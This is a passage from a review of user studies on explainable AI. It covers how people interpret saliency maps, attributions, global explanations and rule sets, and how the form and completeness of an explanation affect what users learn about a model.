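Kim and colleagues didn't establish that the maps were correct, so people's wrong answers may have come from the maps as much as from the difficulty of generalizing from four pictures to a class. They tested two attribution methods, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not. They also proposed an alternative that gives a single score for how much a concept, such as stripes, matters to a class, but they didn't test it on people in this experiment.

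Comparing cases can be difficult even when someone has chosen them to reveal the pattern. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation for each decision was a set of five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. All five shared a feature that the AI used, while other features varied. Participants had to notice, for example, that the background never changed and infer that the AI relied on it, even though it was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned them that too much similarity could be a bad sign.

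On a 100-point scale, participants rated the AI 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not significant. Only five of the 59 participants rated it at least 5 points higher when the background varied. The ratings don't show whether the others overlooked the repetition or noticed it and didn't mind.

Users may understand a model's rule without seeing that it is a bad one. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived from a model can help people learn how it decides even if they know nothing about the task. But they need some knowledge of the task to use the explanation to tell where the model is wrong.

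### Local and general explanations

An attribution is a local explanation, which means it covers a single decision. A general explanation, usually called global, describes the model's behaviour across many inputs, for instance by listing the words that most often push it towards an answer. If users have difficulty inferring a rule from individual cases, a general explanation should help by giving them part of that rule.

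Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, compared the two kinds with 173 participants. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance and so have few useful expectations. Participants guessed the model's answer for each review, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in that answer, and they could see the effect of every edit. Most groups also saw explanations, usually as highlighted words, during the 20 training reviews. After every second training review, participants completed a test review without explanations, for a total of 10.

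One model was linear, so each word had the same coefficient in every review. The other was BERT, a neural language model that can treat a word differently depending on its context. For BERT, some participants saw local attributions from LIME or Integrated Gradients. Others saw the coefficients of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also received a general explanation listing the 20 words most strongly associated with each answer.

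| Model and explanation | Correct guesses of the model's answer | Fall in confidence at test, in percentage points | Answers changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no explanation | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear model, its coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
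| BERT, coefficients of the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

Neither local method helped people manipulate BERT during the test. Integrated Gradients had helped during training, when participants could edit the highlighted words, but the benefit did not carry over to reviews without highlights. The word list had a large and clearly significant effect during the test, even though it came from a model that imitated BERT and did not always agree with it.

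The benefit of the linear model's own coefficients is less certain. Arora and colleagues describe the 3-point gain as significant at the 5% level, but in their table it is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0. A gain makes sense because a coefficient that a user learns from one review applies to all the others.

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the model's answer, even for the linear model. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations, enough to shift the model's answer in one direction, without grasping how all the words in a review combine. The word list suited the editing task because it showed participants which words to add or remove. It was much less useful for guessing the model's answer, which requires weighing those words against the rest of the review.

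Other studies show that a general explanation isn't enough by itself. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), machine learning researchers and practitioners had an accuracy of 0.69 without explanations, 0.65 with general explanations, and 0.82 with general and local ones together. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) found that people were worse at identifying the important features after general explanations than after local ones. This is probably because people who are given a rule still have to apply it to the case in front of them, and a local explanation shows how it applies.

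How much a general explanation helps may also depend on how easily people can check a decision themselves. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), general explanations tended to help when people judged predictions from data, such as the risk that someone would reoffend. When people could check a prediction by reading the text it was based on, general explanations added to their workload without improving their performance.

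## How users read and misread correct explanations

Readers may overlook or misinterpret the information in an attribution, even when it is enough to predict the model's output. An experiment that records only whether people's predictions were right can't show how they used the explanation. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted an AI's decisions. They then collected predictions from 335 people online and used a computer model of reasoning to infer each person's strategy.

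### Four ways to use the scores

In the students' examples, the AI sorted red wines into two types using five measurements, such as alcohol, sulphates and "vinegar taint" (acetic acid). The students first guessed a wine's type from its measurements alone. In the sessions with explanations, they guessed again with the explanation in view before seeing the AI's answer. Some explanations were signed attributions, which used bars of one colour for measurements that favoured Type 1 and another colour for those that favoured Type 2. Others were importance scores, which showed how strongly each measurement supported the AI's answer but not which type the AI had chosen.

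Everyone who saw signed attributions added them up, at least roughly. One student chose Type 1 because alcohol had "a very large red bar", and another counted the bars of each colour.

With importance scores, students had to work out for themselves which type each measurement suggested. Some still added up the evidence, recalling from earlier wines which type each measurement had suggested and then comparing the total scores for the two types. One thought that high sulphates suggested Type 2 but chose Type 1 because the other scores together outweighed the score for sulphates.

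Other students used the highlighted features to match new cases to earlier ones. One saw that alcohol and sulphates had the highest scores, remembered an earlier wine with similar values for those two, and gave the same answer.

A third strategy was to treat the scores as if they were feature values. One student decided that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, without considering how much of either it contained. This is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. If high alcohol favours one type and low alcohol the other, alcohol can get the top score for wines of both types.

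Finally, some students ignored the explanation and relied on a few measurements that seemed to matter for every wine. One stopped using the scores after deciding they "didn't really make sense".

The heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment coloured peaks and valleys alike, so they were more like importance scores than signed attributions. The participants who described only the heatmap may have made the same mistake as the students who looked for patterns in the scores alone.

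### Accuracy with and without the explanation

In the larger study, each person worked on one of three tasks: wine, forest type or whether someone's income was high. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 165 people who failed questions about the display, so the results describe people who could at least read the bars. In each of two sessions, participants had 10 training examples with feedback, then 36 test trials without it. The two explanation groups saw their explanations in half of the test trials.

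| Explanation in training | In the test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions | Shown | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Signed attributions | Removed | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores | Shown | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance scores | Removed | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | None | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

People given signed attributions may have scored high without learning the decision rule, because they could get the answer by adding the bars. On the forest task, their accuracy fell from 95% to 57% when they lost the attributions, no better than the accuracy of people who had never seen an explanation.

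Rawshan and colleagues report that people trained with either explanation generally kept a significant advantage after the explanations were removed. Their tables support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine task. But the study assigned only about a seventh of its participants, roughly 16 people per task, to the group without explanations, so it could easily have missed real learning.

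The study also didn't measure how correct the explanations were. The forest attributions came from SHAP and the others from LIME, which only approximates the model. Some wrong answers on the income and wine tasks may therefore have come from adding up inaccurate scores.

### Which strategies people used and which worked

To infer strategies, Rawshan and colleagues fitted a version of their model for each strategy to a person's answers and kept the version that fitted best. These are the shares when importance scores were on the screen, with ranges across the three tasks:

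| Strategy | Share |
|---|---|
| Adding up the scores | 37–39% |
| Matching cases on the highlighted features | 18–37% |
| Ignoring the scores | 22–35% |
| Treating the scores as feature values | 3–7% |

Random choice was the best fit for 14.2% of participants. While signed attributions were on the screen, the best fit for everyone else was a strategy of adding them up. Once the attributions were removed, only 32–65% kept adding, using what they remembered of earlier attributions. The rest switched to a fixed set of features, which people without explanations also used.

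When importance scores were visible, people who added were the most accurate on all three tasks. Their lead over people who ignored the scores was significant on every task, but their lead over people who matched cases was significant only on the wine task. When no scores were shown, none of the differences between strategies was significant.

These comparisons are partly circular, because the same answers determined both a person's accuracy and their inferred strategy. If adding usually gives the right answer, someone who gets most answers right will tend to fit the adding strategy, however they reached those answers. Randomly assigning people a strategy to learn and then comparing their results would give better evidence.

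### How the model uses memory

The fitted model assumes that people predict a new case by recalling earlier ones. Cases that are more similar or more recent have more influence, and people forget those that are too old. The strength of a remembered case is

S = e^(−αd) / √t

where *d* is its distance from the new case, *t* is the time since the person saw it, and *α* sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The chance of predicting a label is that label's share of the total strength.

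Suppose someone remembers two wines and *α* is 20. A Type 2 wine at a distance of 0.10, seen one unit of time ago, has a strength of 0.135. A Type 1 wine at a distance of 0.05, seen four units ago, has a strength of 0.184. The person would predict Type 1 with a probability of 0.184/0.319, or 58%, because the Type 1 wine's greater similarity outweighs the longer time since it was seen.

Each strategy uses memory differently. A person who matches cases compares only the features with the highest scores, while one who ignores the explanation compares the same few features every time. A person who adds up evidence uses memory to decide which label each feature suggests, then adds up the features for each label, weighting each by its importance.

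For people who saw importance scores, the memory model's average fit corresponds to giving their actual answers a probability of about 0.68. The equivalent figure is about 0.55 for the best of three standard machine learning models and 0.50 for a coin toss. With a penalty for adjustable parameters, the memory model still fits slightly better for people who saw importance scores or no explanation, but a small neural network fits better for those who saw signed attributions. The accuracy of simulated groups closely matched that of the human groups, with a correlation of 0.988, but Rawshan and colleagues had built the simulated groups from the same people's fitted parameters and strategies.

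They then simulated 100 people per condition to generate hypotheses for future studies. The simulations suggest that more training examples would help people predict without explanations, up to a plateau, but would make little difference when people see signed attributions. They also suggest that adding features to each case would lower accuracy without explanations and raise it with signed attributions. No one has tested these predictions with real participants. The simulations also held the mix of strategies constant, whereas real people might stop adding up the bars if they saw nine instead of five.

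### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

Readers can also understand what an explanation states and then draw conclusions outside its scope. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Xuan and colleagues chose models simple enough to explain exactly, so incorrect explanations could not have caused any misreadings.

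Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different disease and patient. A bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall, and a map showed how the prediction for one patient would change with two of the measurements. A counterfactual explanation might give the glucose and BMI values that would have changed a patient's result from high risk to low. The fourth explanation was the full model.

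For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one of them, while the other sounded relevant but couldn't be inferred from it. For instance, the importance chart didn't show whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, because it left out the direction of each feature's effect. The map of glucose and BMI didn't show whether those two features mattered more than the other five.

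| Explanation | Right about the statement it settled | Right that the other was impossible to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Full model | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are derived from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report, and all are below the 33% expected from random guessing. People who did well on statements that the explanations settled were no better at recognising statements that the explanations left unsettled.

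When the explanation did not settle whether a statement was true, participants who answered incorrectly were more confident than those who answered correctly. The difference was significant for the importance chart and the full model. When the explanation did settle the question, those who answered correctly were more confident.

A reluctance to choose "cannot infer" could partly explain this. It was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average. The figures above imply that they chose it about 1.1 times where it was right and 0.8 times where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished between the two. Unsure participants may also have chosen "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know", which would understate confidence in the correct answers.

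Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Their results only weakly support this. The map and the importance chart had the best scores in the first column and the worst in the second, but the study tested four explanations and used different statements for each, so the wording of the statements could have produced the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the statements may have differed in difficulty.

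The study also had no group without explanations, so it is hard to tell where the unsupported conclusions came from. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people assume the features they are looking at must be the most important. But many people already believe that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so participants may have called that statement true without getting it from the chart.

### What readers already believe about the task

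*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, by Chen and colleagues, argues that readers need some knowledge of the task to spot a model's mistakes. Most methods compute explanations from the model alone, so the explanations add no information about the right answer beyond the model's own answer. The paper gives the example of an alien who knows no human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in an article that a model labels as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates that string of characters with that label, but not whether the model is right to do so.

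Chen and colleagues use "intuition" to mean readers' knowledge and beliefs about the task, and they describe two kinds that matter here. Intuitions about relevance concern which features should count. Intuitions about mechanism concern how a feature should affect the answer, for example that more education should mean a higher income. The theory predicts that people with no intuitions will tend to follow the model, and that people with intuitions will agree with the model more often when the explanation fits them.

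Researchers asked 242 people online to judge whether each of eight individuals earned more than $50,000. Participants saw the person's age and education, along with an AI's answer and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", which made it hard to rely on intuition. This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others. The researchers had designed half of the AI's answers to conflict with common beliefs about income, so the gap may show mainly that people reject answers that look wrong to them.

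A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation among the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. The AI told them that someone in their mid-twenties with a master's degree earned more than $50,000, or that someone in their late forties with only a middle-school education earned less. They agreed 90.7% of the time when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age (p = 0.017). The AI's answers were the same in both cases, so the explanation caused the difference, which was small. When the AI's answer conflicted with their beliefs, agreement fell to 25% or less.

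Both predictions held, but Chen and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It also measured agreement with the AI, so it can't show whether intuitions help or hinder people trying to predict the AI's decisions.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed how such beliefs affect the way people read explanations. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, they asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they judged incomes or guessed professions from short biographies. In one case, the AI's answer was "professor" but the highlighted words were medical. The participant reasoned that the person could be a medical professor and accepted the answer, making the explanation fit by adding a detail that wasn't in the highlighted words.

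Participants also reported following the AI because they had no strong view of their own, and some followed it even after finding the highlighted words meaningless. With these attributions, they were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on professions, about the same as the 61.1% and 60.0% they managed alone. These results again concern decisions about the task, but they show that readers may accept an explanation without learning anything from it.

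### Comparing a heatmap with the one the reader would draw

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, model how people use a heatmap to predict the AI itself. They propose that readers start by expecting the AI to give the answer they would give. Readers then imagine the heatmap they would draw to justify each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose imagined heatmap looks more like the real one. For two possible answers, the theory reduces to

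odds after the heatmap = odds before × e^(λD)

where *D* is how much more the heatmap resembles the reader's own for the first answer than for the second, and *λ* is how strongly readers respond to such differences.

For one of their images, the two possible answers were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI answered "quill", so the odds are 0.3 to 0.7. The heatmap has a similarity of 0.7 to the one the reader would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the one for a toaster, and *λ* is 4. Seeing the heatmap multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5, which raises the reader's estimate for "quill" to 68%.

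To test the theory, Yang and colleagues had 41 people predict an image classifier's answers to 89 photographs without heatmaps, and 46 others predict them with heatmaps. Separate groups marked the regions they considered important for each answer, and the researchers averaged their markings. The classifier misclassified 59 of the photographs, but people without heatmaps expected it to be right 73% of the time, as the theory predicts. Heatmaps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and slightly worsened them when it was right.

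All six of the team's preregistered hypotheses held. In an analysis that they had not preregistered, the theory's predicted accuracy for each photograph had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. That figure overstates how much the theory explains about heatmaps, because much of the agreement could come from what people believed before seeing one. Based on the reported changes in accuracy, predictions that used only those prior beliefs would typically be off by about 19 percentage points per photograph. Adding the comparison of heatmaps reduces the error to about 15 points, so most of it remains unexplained. The test also used averages of other people's drawings, so it didn't establish that individual readers compare a heatmap with their own.

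The theory implies that a correct heatmap can mislead. If the model gave one answer by using a region that the reader associates with the other answer, the reader will shift towards the wrong one. Heatmaps lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 photographs. Yang and colleagues call these explanations poor, but they didn't measure correctness, so some may have accurately described a model that used unexpected regions.

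A correct heatmap may also have no effect. Someone asked to justify either "wolf" or "husky" would probably mark the animal both times. A heatmap that highlights the snow resembles neither drawing, so *D* is close to zero and the reader's expectation barely changes, even though the heatmap shows what the model used. Yet in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who studied Grad-CAM heatmaps alongside the model's answers learned to predict a model of this kind with 82.5% accuracy. Readers can evidently learn from several examples to connect an unexpected region with an answer, which the theory of Yang and colleagues doesn't cover.

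## How the form of an explanation affects what users learn

Readers who draw wrong conclusions from a correct explanation might do better if they saw the same content in another form. Testing this requires changing the form while keeping the correctness and the information the same, which is difficult. For example, the signed attributions that worked well in the study by Rawshan and colleagues showed which answer each measurement favoured, while the importance scores did not. Some of the gain, perhaps all of it, came from that extra information.

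### When the explanation is the whole model

An explanation that consists of the model itself is certain to be correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. Like the hiring model, it was a weighted sum, and it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used only those two features, and another used six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's inputs and output. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment.

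In the first experiment, about 1,000 people in four groups studied 10 apartments with the model's prices, then guessed the model's prices for 12 new ones. As the researchers had predicted, people who saw the two-feature model's weights came closest. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even though they had a complete and correct explanation.

The researchers hadn't planned to examine the eight-weight group separately, and they compared it only with the other three groups combined. But their test statistics imply that it did worse than the two black-box groups by about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, implies nearly the same gap. The number of weights may not be the only reason for the gap. The larger model lowered its price estimate for each additional room, to compensate for the overlap between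 rooms and bedrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have found this confusing.

The weights stayed on the screen during the test, so participants could work out an answer without having learned the rule. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants guessed each apartment's price before the model appeared. Those who had seen the two weights with earlier apartments guessed closer to the model's price than other participants did, a hint that they had remembered the weights and begun to use them.

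### Noticing the model's mistakes

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it valued every bathroom equally. After seeing the model's price, participants gave their own estimate. In the first two experiments, people who had seen the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box.

One possible reason is that the weights drew attention away from the odd layout. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights then made no significant difference. In a fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but among those who were warned, the difference was not significant for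 either of two odd apartments (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101). The second result is too uncertain to show that the warning removed the problem completely.

Correcting a model's price and understanding the model are different abilities, and in this case people showed the first without the second. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would account for the apartment's odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. They were wrong about the model's prediction, but their own estimates of the apartment's price were better.

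### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model can also consist of if-then rules, and the same rules can take different forms. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote rules by hand about which meals or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, a rule might be that an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing a fact would alter the result.

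Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rule set, the number of times its conditions recurred and the number of new concepts it introduced. They also varied whether they named a concept or wrote it out in full. In a hiring rule, the two versions might be:

- Interview anyone nearby who has a degree and either experience or a reference.
- "Qualified" means having a degree and either experience or a reference. Interview anyone nearby who is qualified.

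The information is identical, so any difference between them comes from the form. The estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly were these:

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's result | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
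| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |

The last two effects were significant for both meals and medicines after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The effects of length were significant for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, because readers have to find the definition and then return to the rule that uses it.

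None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. However, the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions. The 367 who remained were probably willing and able to spend the extra seconds, whereas a busy user might guess. The rules also stayed visible throughout, so the experiment measured how easily people could use them rather than how well they remembered them. A name that slows readers down at first could still make a rule easier to remember.

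### How colour distorts a score

Most attributions are shown as colours, which users have to turn back into amounts. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how well people do this. Fifty online workers each saw 150 sentences from reviews, with every word shaded according to its supposed importance to a model. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers chose the shades at random, which didn't matter for the test because participants only had to report the importance that the shading indicated.

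The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Participants also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured box. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning, words in short sentences and words that came later in the session also got higher ratings. One participant gave a full stop a low rating despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why it would matter.

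People rated a word lower if other words in the sentence had darker shades, which is a sensible way to read a heatmap that has no fixed scale. Their tendency to rate shorter words lower is harder to defend. If a model relies equally on "not" and "disappointing", a reader will tend to think that it relies less on "not", and may then misjudge how it would treat "not disappointing". Schuff and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict a model's answers, so we can't tell from their results how often such misreadings lead to wrong predictions.

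The effect of word length appeared again when 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task, and when 60 people saw scores from Integrated Gradients instead of random ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also reports the effect for Wikipedia passages, with random scores and with SHAP values. The other influences were less consistent. For instance, sentence length mattered in the first two of Schuff and colleagues' studies but not in the third.

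The third study also tested two remedies. Each participant saw 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bar charts. The bar charts removed the influence of word length. Since they displayed the same scores as the heatmaps, this was an effect of presentation. The colour correction used a statistical model of people's ratings to predict which words they would overrate or underrate, then adjusted the shades to compensate. It reduced the drift in ratings over the session. Neither remedy dealt with every bias. The colour correction also makes the display slightly less accurate, because the shades no longer match the attributions, in order to help people read the attributions correctly.

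### Masks, contours and heatmaps

For images, the designer also decides how much of the attribution to show. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested three ways of drawing Grad-CAM attributions. A mask shows only the pixels above a threshold, contours join points of equal importance like the height lines on a map, and a heatmap colours every pixel by its importance. Each of the 90 participants saw one form. For each of 60 images, they looked at nine versions with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and selected those that captured the object.

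When an attribution overlapped the object only slightly, its form made little difference to whether people accepted it. As the overlap improved, acceptance rose faster for contours and heatmaps than for masks. An increase of 0.1 in intersection over union was associated with participants accepting about 0.85 more of the nine versions for contours, 0.80 more for heatmaps and 0.44 more for masks. For one picture of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the heatmaps, apparently overlooking a faint gap across the bear's waist. Another participant accepted only three of the masks, which cut the bear in two.

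People also accepted more versions of attributions that covered too much (3.6 on average) than of those that covered too little (2.4). The recall score is also higher for attributions that cover too much than for those that cover too little.

A mask does not show how the visible pixels differ in importance, so the three forms contained different information. Participants also judged whether the highlight fitted the object, which does not establish whether it was correct. Still, the experiment shows that the same attribution can look more or less reasonable depending on how it is displayed. This could affect predictions if, as Yang and colleagues propose, people compare a heatmap with the one they would have drawn.

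### When knowing where the model looked is enough

Drawing a heatmap more clearly can help people see which areas it highlights, but for many questions that isn't enough. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for images. Of these, 47 compared people who saw the maps with people who didn't. Just over half of the 47 found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found that the maps did harm, and 70% found no effect. The figures overlap because one study could find all three.

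Maps helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a model relied on something it shouldn't. In two of the studies, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. A later study found, as Colin and colleagues had, that maps helped people learn how a model told similar classes apart but not why it confused them. Müller concludes that a map is useful when knowing which part of the image influenced the model is enough to work out what feature it used. A highlight on the snow behind a wolf is enough, but a highlight on a fox's face isn't, because both kinds of fox that the model has to tell apart have faces.

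Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, except when used to teach categories that people found hard to tell apart. The drawing style made little difference in the two studies that varied it. Among radiologists looking for fractures, only the more experienced did somewhat better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones.

Müller also found that distorting the maps often had surprisingly little effect on performance. This is weak evidence against the importance of correctness, because in many of these tasks people didn't need to know where anything was. People guessing a person's age from a photograph, for instance, already know where the face is. Müller contrasts these tasks with a visual inspection experiment in which people had to find a target and did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. That result is better evidence that a wrong heatmap can do harm than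 the small difference Colin and colleagues found, although the experiment tested how well people did a task about the image, not how well they understood a model.

### Adding examples, concepts and rules

If a heatmap shows only which part of an image affected the model's decision, a designer can add information about which feature mattered there. For a leaf, this might be a row of other leaves with highlighted patches that the model treats as similar. If the patches all have the same branching veins, the user can infer that the veins matter, rather than the colour or the edge. The designer could also name a concept, such as "stripes", and give a score for how strongly the model detected it.

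In Müller's review, 25 studies compared ordinary saliency maps with an extended version or a different kind of explanation, and the ordinary maps did worse in about three quarters of them. Every study that combined a map with examples or concepts found the combination more helpful than the map alone. Similar images or typical examples were also usually better when shown instead of maps. In one study, however, maps were better when the model misclassified something familiar, while examples were better when it correctly classified something unfamiliar.

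Examples and concepts add information that the heatmap did not contain, so these gains don't show that form matters. The comparisons are probably also biased toward the newer methods. Müller notes that researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of their own new methods, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead adds rules, in a display with a row for each feature and a column for each range of its values. The colour of each square shows the average SHAP or LIME attribution in that range, and its size shows how many of the model's rules include the range. Unlike a heatmap of a single decision, this display could distinguish the two lending rules that gave the same attribution for an applicant with $10,000 of credit. Under one rule, the contribution of credit would keep growing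 from left to right, while under the other it would rise and then fall below zero.

Three specialists tried the system and found it useful for identifying influential features, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. With only three participants and no comparison group, the trial can't show whether the system helped anyone understand the model better than a simpler display would have.

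Showing several kinds of explanation can overwhelm people. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, interviewed 39 people as they looked at slides about a model that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms. The slides included SHAP and LIME charts, if-then rules and counterfactual explanations. The mushroom experts' main reaction was feeling overwhelmed, and some of them stopped interpreting the charts and talked about the biology of fungi instead. Everyone saw the same slides, so the interviews can't show which form of explanation caused this reaction or whether fewer would have worked better.

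### What a simpler explanation leaves out

Simplifying an explanation makes it easier to read, but it can also remove the information a user needs. Take the hiring model again, with its 3, 2 and 1 points for a degree, experience and a reference and its pass mark of 4. Suppose an applicant has all three items and knows that the points add up. What the applicant can work out depends on what the company shows:

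| What the applicant sees | Does experience count for more than a reference? | Would the applicant get an interview without the experience? |
|---|---|---|
| "Degree" highlighted | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| The points for each item | Yes | Can't tell |
| The points and the pass mark | Yes | Yes |
| "You need a degree and at least one other item" | Can't tell | Yes |

All four explanations are correct. The last is easy to remember and lets users predict every decision. But if the company raised the pass mark to 5, only someone who knew the points could work out that a degree and a reference would no longer be enough. A neural network is unlikely to have a summary that is both this short and exact, so its designers usually have to give up something that some user will want.

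*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) argues that attribution methods can't describe a model completely, so every method has to keep some information and leave out the rest. The best choice depends on the user. For example, some methods, including LIME, can give a different heatmap each time they run. A radiologist interviewed for the paper worried that one such heatmap could skew a diagnosis and that comparing several might take too long. A model developer wanted to see all the variations because they might reveal more of the irrelevant cues the model had learned to use.

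Removing detail from an explanation doesn't always make it easier to learn from. People predicted the apartment model worst when they saw all eight weights, but in the music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people whose explanations left out parts of the system scored among the lowest. Leaving things out can also mislead users about how much there is to know. The bar charts that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested showed only the top four features, and a reader could easily assume the model used no others.

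Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, but they didn't test this. It would help only users who realise that the simpler version can't answer their question. Many participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues didn't realise this and answered anyway.

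## How practice, guidance and dialogue help users learn from explanations

User support is any help in using an explanation, such as a tutorial, practice with feedback or a conversation with a chatbot. The simplest kind is offering more explanations, so that people who can't find an answer in one can look in another.

### Mistakes that survive a second explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for his chance of getting a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time:

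- A feature importance chart, made with SHAP, showed how much each feature had added to the score or taken from it.
- A counterfactual explanation showed the smallest changes that would have led to a better score.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked which three features had mattered most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained all four answers.

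Participants generally understood what an explanation contained, but they often invented an answer when the explanation didn't give one. For example, four people assumed that if a feature had contributed negatively, Alex should increase it. This can be bad advice. Under the second lending rule from earlier, 3a(2 − a) − 2b, an applicant with $30,000 of credit gets −9 for credit, and more credit would lower the score further.

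Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation had mattered most. All nine judged importance from the slope or shape of the ICE curves. Under the same lending rule, the curve for credit is flat at $10,000, yet credit contributes +3 to that applicant's score. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they leave out details that people need to tell which conclusions are valid. The questions may have encouraged some of the guessing, since asking which three features mattered most implies that the explanation contains the answer.

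Participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained every answer. They often picked one explanation they liked and used it for everything. One person had judged importance from the ICE curves, saw that the importance chart agreed, and took this as proof that the curves were a valid source. Another couldn't make sense of the importance chart and ignored it.

Finally, participants asked questions of a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. It didn't tell them why their original explanation had been unsuitable, and their mistakes often persisted. One participant read about feature importance but still preferred to get it from the ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues give examples of such mistakes but don't report how common they were.

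### Stating the limit and supplying what is missing

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that deals with the wrong conclusion before it answers the question. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know. Someone looking at an ICE curve might ask which feature mattered most.
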